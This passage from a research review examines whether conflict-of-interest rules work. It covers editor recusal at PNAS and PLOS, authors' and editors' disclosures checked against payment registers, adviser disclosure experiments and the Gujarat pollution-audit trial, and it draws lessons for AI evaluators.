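| PNAS, July 2011 | up to 24 months | −1.83 (p = 0.029) | −0.10 (p < 0.001) | −0.55 (p = 0.365) |
| PNAS, January 2014 | 25 to 48 months | −0.16 (p = 0.783) | −0.02 (p = 0.373) | −0.89 (p = 0.284) |
| PLOS, May 2015 | up to 60 months | +0.26 (p = 0.233) | −0.01 (p = 0.158) | +0.08 (p = 0.66) |

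The PNAS result for 2014 is too imprecise to show that the longer window had no effect. Its p-value implies a margin of error of a little over one point, so the true immediate change could be between a fall of 1.3 points and a rise of 1.0. The estimated change in slope, if real, would amount to a fall of about one point over four years.

The control group is also weaker here. Liu and colleagues used collaborations from the past 24 months as the control, rather than those more than 48 months old, which the change did not affect. PNAS had banned editors from handling papers by such recent collaborators since July 2011, the middle of the five-year "before" period, and the rate of these papers was still falling.

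The longer window may well have had less effect than the original ban. An editor who learned the rule in 2011 had little reason to read it again, and might never have noticed the change from 24 months to 48. Papers from three or four years ago are also easier to forget. But the data don't show whether the longer window had a weak effect or none.

PLOS publishes many more papers, and its estimate is more precise. The margin of error is about 0.4 points, which makes an immediate fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. For comparison, recent collaborators handled 4.6% of the PLOS papers in the whole dataset. A slow decline is harder to exclude, because the estimated change in slope would add up to about half a point over four years. The control group of collaborations more than 60 months old showed no jump either, so there is no sign that another event pushed the rate up and masked a fall.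 So PLOS is the better example of a publisher that wrote a rule and saw little or no change in who handled its papers.

### What failed

These results don't fit well with the study's present title, *Current policies governing editorial conflicts of interest are ineffective*. The first version, from July 2023, had a more neutral title, *Editors handle their collaborators' submissions despite explicit policies*, but made stronger claims. In it, Liu, AlShebli and Rahwan (2023) wrote that five of the six publishers, including PLOS, explicitly prohibited editors from handling recent collaborators' papers. They also argued that PNAS had clearly not enforced its ban, because the rate did not drop to zero.

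The September 2025 version is worded more carefully. It describes the PLOS text as a recommendation and calls the ban a "likely" cause of the fall at PNAS, whereas the first version treated the control group as confirmation. It also adds the comparison between 13.3% and 6.9%. According to the discussion, conflict policies may have an effect even when publishers do not enforce them. The second version therefore has stronger evidence that a rule can change editors' behaviour, although its title is more dismissive.

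PNAS's 2011 ban said that recent collaborators "must be excluded as editors", but four years later they still handled about one paper in fifteen. It is fair to call the ban "ineffective" if it was meant to stop the practice. However, it probably did change behaviour, and may have halved the rate.

The problem at PNAS was noncompliance. Compliance is harder to judge at PLOS, because its rule let editors decide whether to step aside. An unchanged rate shows that editors used that option little more than before, but not that they disobeyed the rule.

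### Why editors kept handling collaborators' papers

Optional wording is the most obvious explanation for the result at PLOS, but three rule changes are too few to confirm it. The only change with a detectable effect was a new ban, and the PLOS change, the only one that left recusal to the editor's judgement, had none. PNAS's 2014 change had no detectable effect either, though it also used "must". The two publishers also differ in size, prestige and the kind of editor they recruit, which could explain the difference in results.

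A ban also depends on someone noticing the tie. If the journal doesn't check, the editor has to remember every co-author from the past few years, compare them with the author list and disclose any match. In 2019 PLOS ONE retracted a 2014 genetics paper because of problems with its images and data, and noted that the editor had worked at the same institution as one of the authors. A spokesperson said that since the paper's publication PLOS had begun to check routinely for competing interests between editors and authors, according to Retraction Watch's *PLOS ONE realizes an academic editor had a conflict of interest* (2019). The spokesperson did not say when the checks began, but they were in place by October 2019, so they overlapped with at least the last months of the five years that Liu and colleagues studied after the 2015 change.

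Editors evidently still handle papers by people they have worked with. On 15 October 2026, J. Di Scala and colleagues presented a tool that searches publication data for past collaborations between editors and authors. Retraction Watch's *Thousands of research studies violate journal policies on collaborations* (2026) reports that they found more than 10,000 papers at PLOS and MDPI that breached the publishers' policies. *Ribuan Artikel Ilmiah Memiliki Potensi Konflik Kepentingan antara Editor dan Penulis* (2026), from the Indonesian site ScienceWatchdog.id, gives the count as 10,695 out of more than 500,000 articles, or about 2%, and calls them potential conflicts. "Potential conflicts" suits PLOS better than "breaches", at least under the 2015 wording, which allowed an editor to handle a recent collaborator's paper. The total also isn't enough to tell whether the checks helped, because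 that would require rates from before and after they began.

Liu and colleagues put more weight on the lack of consequences. Their rates for PNAS and PLOS imply that about 15,700 papers had an editor who had recently worked with an author or shared an institution with one. Of the papers with such ties that they identified, only three had been retracted for reasons that included the tie. Many of the papers broke no rule, but an editor who ignored the rule had little reason to expect consequences.

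The consequences can be severe when a journal does act. In the best-known case, from 2021, PNAS retracted a paper that the marine ecologist Jane Lubchenco had edited even though one of its authors was her brother-in-law and former doctoral student. The paper also contained an error, but editor in chief May Berenbaum said the conflict alone would have been enough for a retraction. In August 2022 the National Academy of Sciences barred Lubchenco, by then a White House official, from its publications, programmes and honours for five years, according to Retraction Watch's *White House official banned from publishing in PNAS following retraction* (2022). Lubchenco accepted the sanctions and called the editing an error of judgement.

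Liu and colleagues describe this as PNAS's first retraction involving an editor's conflict of interest. It came ten years after the ban, which complicates their argument about enforcement. The rate at PNAS fell between 2011 and 2016, even though the journal had never retracted a paper for this reason. The fall can't have required fear of retraction, though a real prospect of retraction might have made it larger. The three rule changes don't show how much larger, because none of them came with new checks or penalties at a known date. Liu and colleagues could only compare one wording of the rules with another.

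Rules without penalties are common in scholarly publishing. An abstract in the Peer Review Congress' *Organizers and Advisory Board* covers the conflict policies of leading scholarly organisations. Of 115 policies for editors or members of grant committees, 79 both required disclosure and described how to manage a disclosed conflict, but only 7 dealt with enforcing these rules.

Journals also rarely retract a paper over a conflict alone. *Retraction and correction of scientific articles due to conflicts of interest* (2026) found 748 retractions in the Retraction Watch database that mentioned a conflict of interest. It was the sole stated reason in only 32. Journals usually cited it alongside other problems, such as compromised peer review or disputed authorship. These figures cover other conflicts besides editors' ties to authors, so retractions over such ties alone must be rarer still.

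A shortage of experts may also explain some of the remaining ties, but probably not most of them. Liu and colleagues used citation networks to estimate how close each editor's research was to a submission. For more than 70% of the papers with a tie, another editor on the same board had no tie and did research closer to the paper. They do not know whether that editor had time to take it on. For the rest, avoiding the tie would have meant choosing a less suitable editor. At PNAS, they found no evidence that the average match between editors and papers became worse after the 2011 ban.

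Liu and colleagues want publishers to connect their submission systems to publication databases, so that the software flags a tie before an editor starts work. The publisher would then require a public statement of the tie and of any safeguard, such as a second editor. If an undisclosed tie was discovered later, the publisher could issue a notice, arrange a new review or retract the paper. They prefer this to relying on recusal, partly because of their survey experiment on how disclosure affects readers' trust.

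### Recusals without declarations

The study measures only actions that change which editor is named on a published paper. Liu and colleagues could not calculate the rate at which editors declared conflicts before or after any of the three changes, because the publishers keep those declarations private.

This matters most for PLOS, whose 2015 policy required editors to declare competing interests but left recusal to their judgement. The published rate would have stayed the same if every editor had started declaring recent collaborators in May 2015 and the journals had let them all continue, or if no editor had ever declared anything. The difference might matter a great deal to a journal's managers, who can appoint a second editor or read a decision more closely only if they know about the tie.

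The fall at PNAS is also ambiguous. Some editors may have declared a tie and handed the paper back. Others may have turned down the assignment without giving a reason, or staff may have looked up the authors and chosen a different editor from the start. In the last two cases, the action rate rises while the declaration rate stays the same or falls. To find out which happened, researchers would need the journals' internal correspondence from 2011, or another field where both ties and declarations are on record.

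## How often ties are declared when an outside record can check them

In American medicine, both ties and declarations are on record. Drug and device companies must report their payments to Open Payments, a public US government database. It started in August 2013 and covers every transfer of value over $10 to a US doctor, according to *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it*. Because the company reports the payment, it stays in the database even if the doctor leaves it off a journal's disclosure form. Researchers can therefore take a set of papers, look up each author's payments for the period the form covers and check how many were declared.

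Few other countries have a register as complete. French and Portuguese law also requires companies to disclose payments, but industry associations run most other registers, and many of these let doctors opt out. In Britain, only an estimated 55% of payments appear under an individual's name.

### Doctors' declarations and Open Payments

*Extent, transparency and impact of industry funding for pelvic mesh research* covers 247 American doctors who wrote studies of a surgical implant. Over a three-year period, 149 of them received more than $100 from industry. Only 28 of the 149 (19%) declared a conflict of interest. Another 101 stated that they had no conflict, and 20 made no statement. Of the doctors who declared nothing, 54 had received small sums, between $100 and $1,000, but leaving them out raises the declaration rate only to 29% (28/95).

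Published disclosure rates depend heavily on who is counted. *Potential conflict of interest of SAGES annual meeting presentations* covers 683 authors at a surgical society's 2023 and 2024 meetings and reports that 88% disclosed their significant ties properly, but that figure includes everyone who had no significant tie to disclose. Of the 165 authors who had one, 83 (50%) disclosed something. Of those 83, 37 left out at least one company that had paid them, so only 28% of the 165 disclosed everything.

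The same problem affects a study of 344 American oncologists who wrote up 43 drug trials. Among those who had received payments, about 43% did not fully disclose them. The limbic, a medical news site, reported the figure as 32%, which is a share of all 344, including the quarter who had received no payments according to HemOnc Today's *One-third of oncologist authors fail to disclose industry payments* (2018).

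Nguyen, Joly-Chevrier and colleagues (2023), in *Financial Disclosures Reported by Industry Among Authors*, started with 149 ophthalmology guideline authors who had declared nothing and found payments to 81 (54%). This shows how far readers can trust a statement of "no conflicts", but it isn't a declaration rate, because it excludes authors who did declare.

Researchers comparing drugs for inflammatory bowel disease declared their ties much more often. *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Propensity Score-Matched Studies Evaluating Biologics and Biosimilars* found 116 researchers with relevant payments, of whom 89 declared all of them and 12 declared some. The table compares the four groups on the same basis.

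| Authors | Number with payments | Declared at least some | Declared everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pelvic mesh studies | 149 | 19% | – |
| Surgical meetings | 165 | 50% | 28% |
| Oncology trials | about 258 | – | about 57% |
| Bowel disease studies | 116 | 87% | 77% |

Part of the spread comes from differences in which payments the studies counted. The pelvic mesh study counted any payments that added up to more than $100, while the bowel disease study counted only those relevant to the paper. El-Rayess reviewed earlier comparisons of this kind, up to February 2017, in *Assessing concordance of financial conflicts of interest disclosures with payments’ databases*. In the median study, 81% of authors made declarations that did not fully match the payment records, and 43% made declarations that did not match at all. El-Rayess rated only three of the studies as high quality and warned that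 weak methods may have exaggerated the problem. Underreporting is common in medicine, but the measured rate varies between studies.

Editors are harder to check than authors, because journals seldom publish what editors declare. *Conflicts of interest of editors of medical journals* (Haque, Minhajuddin and colleagues, 2018) found payments to 320 of 703 editors at 60 influential American journals. It found a conflict policy for editors at only 34 of the journals, and only seven published the editors' disclosures. *Evaluation of Journal Editor Conflict of Interest Disclosures and Remuneration Transparency* (Hauptman, Price and Heidel) looked at 54 cancer and heart journals whose lead editors had received more than $5,000. The websites of 25 had a generic policy statement, and three named the companies or the amounts. The other editors may have told their journals privately, but readers could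 not tell.

### Editors of social media research

Technology companies have no equivalent of Open Payments, so researchers have to piece ties together from several sources. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, did this for 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, PNAS and four related journals. They looked for ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X through funding, employment or papers written with the companies' employees. They searched OpenAlex, a database of scholarly publications, and the companies' announcements of grants and fellowships, then confirmed every funding and employment tie by hand from another source. They counted ties that fell within the period covered by the journal's own disclosure rule, which was three years at *Nature*, four at PNAS and five at *Science*.

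They also identified 80 academics who had edited 167 of the manuscripts, and read the editors' CVs they could find. The table gives their main estimates with 95% credible intervals. Under their statistical model, each interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value.

| Measure | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Articles with an author who had a tie | 49% | 43–55% |
| Articles in which a reader could find any tie | 20% | 15–25% |
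| Articles with a tie, among 227 that declared no competing interests | 42% | 36–49% |
| Academic editors with a tie | 34% | 23–43% |
| Articles with a tied editor, among those with academic editors | 35% | 27–42% |
| Articles by the editor's current or recent co-authors, among those with tied editors | 11% | 5–18% |
| Years of company funding to editors that public records showed | 14% | 5–25% |

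The declaration rate for articles is about 40% (20/49), even when a mention in the acknowledgements counts as a declaration. No article disclosed an editor's tie, though Bak-Coleman and colleagues could not see what editors had told the journals in private. They also found no clear increase in disclosure by authors over time.

About 58 of the 167 manuscripts had a tied editor, so the 11% figure represents only about six articles. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no editor without industry ties who had handled a co-author's paper, and the difference is larger than chance would easily produce. But an editor who publishes with many people is more likely both to have a co-author at Google and to receive a co-author's manuscript, so the difference doesn't show that industry ties make editors careless about recusal.

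For editors, the researchers could compare the funding listed on CVs with the funding that appears in published declarations or lists of award winners. Public records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor, which is the most important figure for anyone who wants to copy the method. The researchers could still have identified more than 14% of the editors with ties, because one public year is enough to identify an editor whom Meta funded for ten. They lacked CVs for most authors, so they probably missed many of the authors' ties.

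A declaration rate looks higher than it is when the search for ties misses undeclared ones. Suppose ten people have ties and four declare them, so the true rate is 40%. A search that finds those four and only two of the others gives a rate of 67%. Searches tend to err in this direction because one way to find a person's funding is to read their declarations in earlier papers, and this doesn't work for someone who never declares anything. Public data also omit consulting, shares, unrestricted gifts and jobs that led to no publications, all of which could matter for an AI evaluator.

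### One journal before and after a new form

None of these comparisons measures the effect of a policy, because each covers people already working under one. The closest thing to a test is Baethge's (2013) *The effect of a conflict of interest disclosure form using closed questions*, a study of *Deutsches Ärzteblatt*, the German Medical Association's journal. Baethge worked in the journal's editorial office.

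Before 2005, the journal's instructions told authors to state their conflicts of interest, but the journal did not require anything in writing, and no articles carried a declared conflict. In 2005 the journal began to require a signed statement, and the share of articles with a declared conflict rose to about 30%. On the form, the journal defined a conflict, gave examples and then made one open request: "Please state all conflicts of interest as defined above".

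In February 2011 the journal replaced this request with 16 yes-or-no questions. One was whether the author had been paid for a lecture on the topic, and an author who answered yes had to give details. The lookback window stayed at five years. Baethge compared all the original and review articles from 2010 with those from 2012, and did the same for two German journals that had kept their open questions.

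| Journal | Authors declaring a conflict, 2010 | 2012 | Articles with a declared conflict, 2010 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deutsches Ärzteblatt* (new form) | 19.1% | 39.6% | 32.3% | 70.1% |
| *Deutsche Medizinische Wochenschrift* | 9.0% | 12.1% | 15.7% | 19.4% |
| *Der Nervenarzt* | 24.4% | 19.9% | 39.4% | 30.7% |

The rise at *Deutsches Ärzteblatt* is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.00001), and the small changes at the other two journals went in opposite directions. The new form probably caused most of the rise. Baethge could not rule out other causes, because the study had only two control journals and no random assignment, but knew of no major change at any of the three journals in that period.

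Baethge did not check the declarations against a register, so the study gives the share of all authors who declared something, not the declaration rate. If authors were as likely to have ties in 2010 as in 2012, and both forms covered the same ties, the old form drew declarations from at most 48% of authors with ties (19.1/39.6). The share would be lower if some authors with ties did not declare them in 2012. The forms may not have covered the same ties, because the old one asked authors to decide what counted as a conflict, while the new one asked about specific payments and relationships. Some of the extra declarations may therefore be of ties that authors had honestly considered harmless.

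The 2005 change is at least as interesting for a study of published policies, though it had no control group. The journal already had a public rule asking for disclosure, but its articles disclosed no conflicts until it made authors sign a form.

More conflict statements don't always lead to more declared ties. *Conflicts of interest and industry funding declared in systematic reviews of interventions* found that the share of medical reviews with a conflict statement rose from 79% in 2010 to 94% in 2019. The share declaring a personal financial conflict was 23% in 2010 and 22% in 2019, excluding reviews from China, which declared none in either year. Without a register of ties, readers can't tell whether authors had no more ties to report or many of the added statements wrongly said "none".

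### Why people leave ties out

A register can show that someone left out a tie, but not why. Eisner, Humphreys and colleagues (2015), in *Disclosure of Financial Conflicts of Interests in Interventions*, came closer to the reasons by writing to the journals. They examined 134 articles on four commercial family-support programmes, each co-written by the programme's developer, whose financial interest was already public knowledge. Only about a third of the articles disclosed it adequately. The researchers then asked editors about the other 92:

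- For 16 articles, the journal had had no disclosure policy at the time.
- For another 16, the journal had mishandled the declaration, in most cases by failing to print a correct one.
- For 49, the authors supplied a new or corrected declaration when the editor asked.
- The remaining 11 either needed no correction or were never resolved.

Some ties go undeclared because journals don't ask about them, and this is the easiest cause to remove. In *Conflict of interest policies for editors and peer reviewers in medical journals*, Korfitsen, Krejčíková and colleagues found that only 14% of 250 medical journals required editors to disclose that they had collaborated with a manuscript's authors. *Requirements of Clinical Journals for Authors’ Disclosure* found that only 37% of 116 clinical journals with a policy for authors asked about ties outside the submitted work. In Eisner and colleagues' sample,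 40% of articles disclosed the developer's interest when the journal had an explicit policy, compared with 16% when it had none. Some of that difference may be due to the field, since medical journals also had much higher disclosure rates than other journals.

A policy can also fix vague rules by listing the ties that count, which leaves less to individual judgement. Someone with a Google grant might sincerely think it irrelevant to a paper about Twitter, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted it because they held that research on a competitor's product warrants disclosure. Wong, Avalos and Callaham (2019), in *Industry payments to physician journal editors*, describe journals' requirements as detailed for authors but nonspecific for editors. The German journal's results suggest that specific questions make a large difference.

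People could plausibly forget a $200 dinner from four years ago, and yes-or-no questions probably help by reminding them. But forgetting is a poor explanation for failing to disclose large sums. In *Disclosure of Conflict of Interest at a Professional Surgical Society Annual Meeting*, 37 of 73 surgical authors with significant ties did not disclose them, and these 37 had received an average of $93,056. Long relationships are also hard to forget, yet social media researchers with ten years of industry ties disclosed them in about 58% of their papers, only slightly more often than those with one year. An organisation could reduce forgetting further by filling in the form from publication and payment records and asking staff to correct it.

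It is unknown how much of the rest is concealment. In Eisner and colleagues' study, every author whom editors contacted supplied a declaration, including some who had originally stated that they had no conflict. They may have been careless the first time, or they may have disclosed only because someone had noticed. A written rule does little to stop someone who intends to hide a tie unless somebody checks, and journals rarely promise to check. *Public health journals' requirements for authors to disclose funding* examined 163 disclosure policies and found none that described a procedure for verifying declarations. Only 10% clearly mentioned consequences for failing to disclose.

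Publishing the policy may still help, because it gives outsiders a standard to cite when they complain. Eisner and colleagues got corrections for 90% of the articles they queried at journals with a published policy, and 49% at journals without one. Part of that gap arises because editors who had never asked for a declaration saw nothing to correct.

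## Experiments on disclosure and on how auditors are hired and paid

A corrected declaration helps only if it changes what readers believe or how the person with the conflict of interest behaves. Experiments can isolate these effects in a way that journal records can't, because researchers randomly assign people to different rules. The most relevant experiments cover readers' trust in scientific findings, the honesty of paid advisers and the accuracy of pollution audits in India.

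### Readers' trust in a finding

Liu and colleagues tested disclosure on the general public. They recruited respondents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analysed responses from 455 people in each of two groups. Everyone read summaries of three invented social science articles, in random order, with a short biography of each author. Respondents then rated their trust in each finding and each author on a seven-point scale.

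Both groups were told that the second article's editor had a tie to its author. One group learned that the tie was not public, while the other read a public statement that disclosed the tie and described what the journal had done to keep the decision impartial. The table compares ratings of the second article with ratings of the first, whose editor had no tie to the author. The effect size, Cohen's d, is the difference in average trust divided by the standard deviation, and 0.2 conventionally counts as small.

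| Comparison | Trust in the finding | Trust in the author |
|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed tie against no tie | lower (d = 0.161, p < 0.001) | no detectable difference (d = 0.035, p = 0.41) |
| Disclosed tie against no tie | no detectable difference (d = 0.038, p = 0.40) | higher (d = 0.160, p < 0.001) |
| Disclosed tie against undisclosed tie | higher (d = 0.220, p < 0.001) | higher, but short of the study's threshold (d = 0.143, p = 0.031) |

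Liu and colleagues registered their plan in advance, but it did not include the comparison between a disclosed tie and no tie. The result is still fairly precise, with a margin of error of about 0.09 standard deviations by a rough calculation from the published statistics, so the statement is unlikely to have lowered trust in the finding by more than about 0.05. Ratings of the third article, which had no tie, did not differ detectably from ratings of the first. Respondents therefore didn't extend their distrust to other papers, and the fall for the second article was probably not just fatigue.

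It is less clear what restored the trust, because the statement both disclosed the tie and described safeguards, and either could have reassured people. Separating the two effects would require a group that read only about the tie, and perhaps another that read only about the safeguards. The note in the other group also combined two pieces of bad news, that the editor had a tie and that nobody had made it public. Ordinary readers of a paper with a hidden tie learn neither, so they would presumably trust it as much as any other paper until someone exposed the tie.

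The study also couldn't test whether readers' trust was justified, because the articles were invented. If an editor's friendship with an author really had led to a lenient decision, readers should have trusted the paper less, and a statement that restored their trust would have misled them. Respondents gave their ratings immediately after reading, so Liu and colleagues don't know whether the effects last. They also don't know whether scientists would react the same way.

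### When disclosure makes advice worse

Laboratory games with a known right answer can measure accuracy as well as trust. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked "estimators" to guess the value of a jar of coins and paid them for accuracy. Advisers with better information about the jar suggested a value to them. Some advisers earned whatever their estimator earned, while others earned money only if the estimator guessed too high. Some of the advisers with this conflict had to disclose it in a handwritten note, and the others kept it hidden.

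*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes an experiment in which advisers exaggerated more when they disclosed their conflict of interest. The estimators they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it, so advisers earned more with disclosure and estimators earned less. A later experiment with house prices in Pittsburgh had similar results.

In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) repeated the test with 97 pairs of people and a grid of 900 dots. The adviser knew that 409 dots were filled in, while the advisee saw only nine of the 900. The advisee earned $5 for a guess within ten dots of the correct number. The adviser earned $5 if the guess was too high, and $10 if it was at least 100 dots too high.

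Advisers who had to disclose this arrangement overstated the number by 91.5 dots on average, compared with 28.9 for those who did not have to. Their advisees guessed about 100 dots too high, compared with 14 for advisees who saw no disclosure. Advisees who saw the disclosure trusted the advice less, rating it 3.0 out of 5 instead of 3.5, but their guesses were no better.

Two mechanisms might explain why advisers behaved worse. One is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers inflate their advice because they expect the listener to discount it. The other is moral licensing, in which advisers feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) tested both. The evidence for strategic exaggeration was mixed. Many advisers who changed their advice after disclosure exaggerated more, but a smaller group toned it down to remain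 believable. Moral licensing had stronger support, as participants judged biased advice less unethical if the adviser had disclosed the conflict first.

Advisees know that the adviser gains from a high guess, but they can't easily correct for this because they don't know how much the adviser has exaggerated. People also find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it. Cain, in a doctoral thesis also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes an older experiment in which people's guesses at the date of Attila the Hun's defeat in Europe moved towards a number based on their own telephone number. Cain adds that most people think of conflicts of interest as deliberate corruption, although the bias is more often unintentional. Someone who trusts an evaluator's honesty might therefore make no allowance for a disclosed tie.

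Disclosing a conflict can also pressure people to follow the advice. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a game in which people chose between two dice rolls for prizes, one worth more than twice as much on average as the other. Some advisers would win a roll of their own only if the chooser took the worse option. When these advisers recommended that option, 52% of choosers took it if the conflict was undisclosed and 81% if it was disclosed. Choosers who knew about the conflict trusted the advice less but were more uncomfortable refusing it, since a refusal might look like an accusation. They were less likely to comply if they learned of the conflict privately from someone else, had time to think, or chose out of the adviser's sight. Readers of a published evaluation usually have time to think and make their decisions out of the evaluator's sight, so the effect is probably weaker for them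 than for a patient facing a doctor.

### When disclosure keeps advisers out of conflicts

Sah and Loewenstein ran two more experiments that, unlike these games, let advisers refuse the conflict. Advisers chose to be paid either $5 if the advisee guessed accurately or $10 if the advisee guessed at least 100 dots too high. One experiment used 101 pairs from Pittsburgh, and the other used 248 university alumni as advisers. The table compares both with the original version.

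| Experiment | Disclosure rule | Advisers with a conflict | Average overstatement (dots) | Advisees within ten dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict unavoidable | none | 100% | 28.9 | 27.5% |
| | mandatory | 100% | 91.5 | 13.0% |
| Choice, Pittsburgh residents | none | 63% | 62.1 | 14% |
| | mandatory | 33% | 7.9 | 35% |
| Choice, alumni | none | 39% | 56.7 | 30% |
| | mandatory | 16% | 22.9 | 51% |
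| | voluntary | 24% | 31.9 | 52% |

Mandatory disclosure roughly halved the share of advisers who accepted the conflict, and the average advice improved because fewer advisers had a reason to lie. But the alumni who accepted the conflict were no more honest when they had to disclose it. They overstated the number of dots by about 146 with mandatory disclosure and 144 without. Alumni who refused the conflict were accurate to within a dot on average.

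Sah and Loewenstein asked the advisers for their reasons. In the Pittsburgh experiment, about three-quarters of those who refused the conflict gave an ethical reason. People may flatter themselves when they explain a choice, but refusing did cost these advisers money. Those who accepted earned $3.33 on average, and those who refused earned $1.79.

Voluntary disclosure worked about as well as mandatory disclosure among the alumni, partly because the researchers told advisees whenever an adviser had chosen not to disclose, and advisers knew they would. Every adviser who refused the conflict disclosed that they had none, and 11 of the 20 who accepted it disclosed it. Readers outside a laboratory often fail to notice that a statement is missing. Sah and Loewenstein cite research on films, which earn more when studios withhold them from critics than when critics review them badly. An evaluator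 could address this by including a conflict statement in every report, even when it has nothing to declare.

The distinction between avoidable and unavoidable conflicts applies only roughly to AI evaluators. An evaluator can turn down a consulting fee or a job interview. They can't undo a joint paper from last year, but they can still decline the assignment. If evaluators dislike publishing their ties, a disclosure rule might make them more willing to recuse themselves, though none of these games tested recusal.

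Researchers disagree about how well these results carry over to real professions. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. The first dot experiment, in which disclosure backfired, was also unrealistic, because its advisers were anonymous and knew the exact answer. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, used coin jars again but gave advisers a reputation to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

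Loewenstein and colleagues also report that people discounted conflicted advice more when they saw a second opinion, but only if they received both opinions together, both advisers' interests were clear and the conflicted advice was obviously biased. Few readers of an AI evaluation could count on all three conditions.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Competition for clients has the opposite effect when the client is the party under examination. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many heavily polluting factories must submit a yearly environmental audit under a scheme that the state's High Court introduced in 1996. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. On paper, the court's safeguards limited an audit firm to three years in a row with the same factory and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports.

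Factories could still buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200–300). They paid about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of factory, cost about 40,000. At these prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the required measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories. They kept 240 under the old rules and randomly assigned 233 to new ones for 2009 and 2010. The new rules had four parts:

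- Random assignment: the researchers drew an auditor for each factory, which had to accept the choice.
- Central pay: the auditor received 45,000 rupees from a common pool, whatever the report contained.
- Back-checks: staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditor's readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
- Accuracy bonuses, in the second year only: the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

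The bonuses left average pay at 45,000 rupees. For each pollutant, the researchers scored accuracy as follows:

error = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of back-check readings

They averaged these errors separately for air and water pollutants, then averaged the two results. An auditor whose readings matched the back-checks exactly scored zero.

Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also took readings at a sample of factories still audited under the old rules. These readings had no consequences for the auditors, but they let Duflo and colleagues compare the auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups.

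### What the auditors and factories did

Auditors under the old rules reported that 93% of factories met the limit for suspended particles, a common air pollutant, but 59% of readings in the back-checks exceeded it. The auditors placed 73% of their readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, while only 19% of back-check readings fell in that range. They presumably thought it safer to report narrow compliance than very clean air.

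The table shows false reporting across all pollutants. Each figure is the percentage of auditors' readings in a range minus the percentage of back-check readings in that range.

| Range of the reading | Old rules | New rules | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere within the legal limit | 28.8 points | 5.4 points | 81% |
| Just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 27.0 points | 8.5 points | 69% |

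False reports of compliance fell by about four-fifths but did not disappear. Nicholas Ryan, one of the researchers, told the MIT Energy Initiative that the auditors were "more than three-quarters of the way there".

The result doesn't seem to be due to better auditors volunteering for the new system. Nine audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the first year, and 15 did in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new rules. The equivalent comparison for the gap between audits and back-checks is less certain (p = 0.12) because it uses far fewer readings. Still, the best explanation is that the same firms reported differently depending on who hired, paid and checked them.

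About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower among the factories under the new rules. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, so the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. A few extremely dirty factories under the old rules account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

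Factories had reason to care what the auditors reported. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off water or electricity at about a tenth of them, and it reserved its harshest penalties for those far above the pollution limit. Increasing inspections without improving audits achieved less. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the team's report to its funder, describes a parallel test in which the regulator doubled its inspections from two a year to four. Inspectors cited more violations, but a preliminary analysis found no significant fall in pollution.

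### Why the parts of the package cannot be separated

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central pay and back-checks together, so the trial measures their joint effect. Testing each part alone would have required more factories than they had. They also expected some parts to fail without the others. If factories could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with back-checks. If nobody checked the auditors' work, a factory could bribe a randomly assigned auditor. If the fee didn't cover the cost of sampling, even an independent auditor would have a reason to invent the numbers.

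The bonuses are easier to assess because they started a year later. At the start of the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old-rules group. This suggests that paying for accuracy had its own effect, but the estimate depends on assumptions about how reporting would have changed without the bonuses. More audit firms also took part in the second year, and the researchers had just shown auditors how accurate their earlier readings were, so the bonuses may not explain the whole increase.

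The evidence on back-checks is more tentative. After a recent back-check at a factory under the old rules, auditors became more accurate at other factories under those rules, perhaps because they realised that someone might check them there too. A recent back-check made no difference under the new rules, where auditors already expected checks.

Higher pay alone is an unlikely explanation, because extra income would have given a firm more resources for all its audits, yet firms that worked under both systems reported differently in each. The higher fee may still have helped by covering the cost of real measurements and giving auditors more to lose.

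### Disclosing a tie or removing the incentive

None of these experiments compared disclosure directly with a change of incentives. But the old system in Gujarat came close to complete disclosure, because the scheme required factories to hire and pay their auditors, so the regulator knew about the financial tie behind every report. It responded by treating the reports as useless for enforcement and reviewing them mostly as a formality. Knowing about the tie kept the regulator from believing false readings but did not make auditors report more accurately.

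The adviser experiments also favour removing the incentive. Disclosure improved advice when it led advisers to refuse a conflict, but made advice worse when they could not refuse it. A conflict policy that only increases declarations may therefore do little for the accuracy of evaluations. A policy is more likely to improve accuracy if it also leads people to give up a payment or hand over an assignment.

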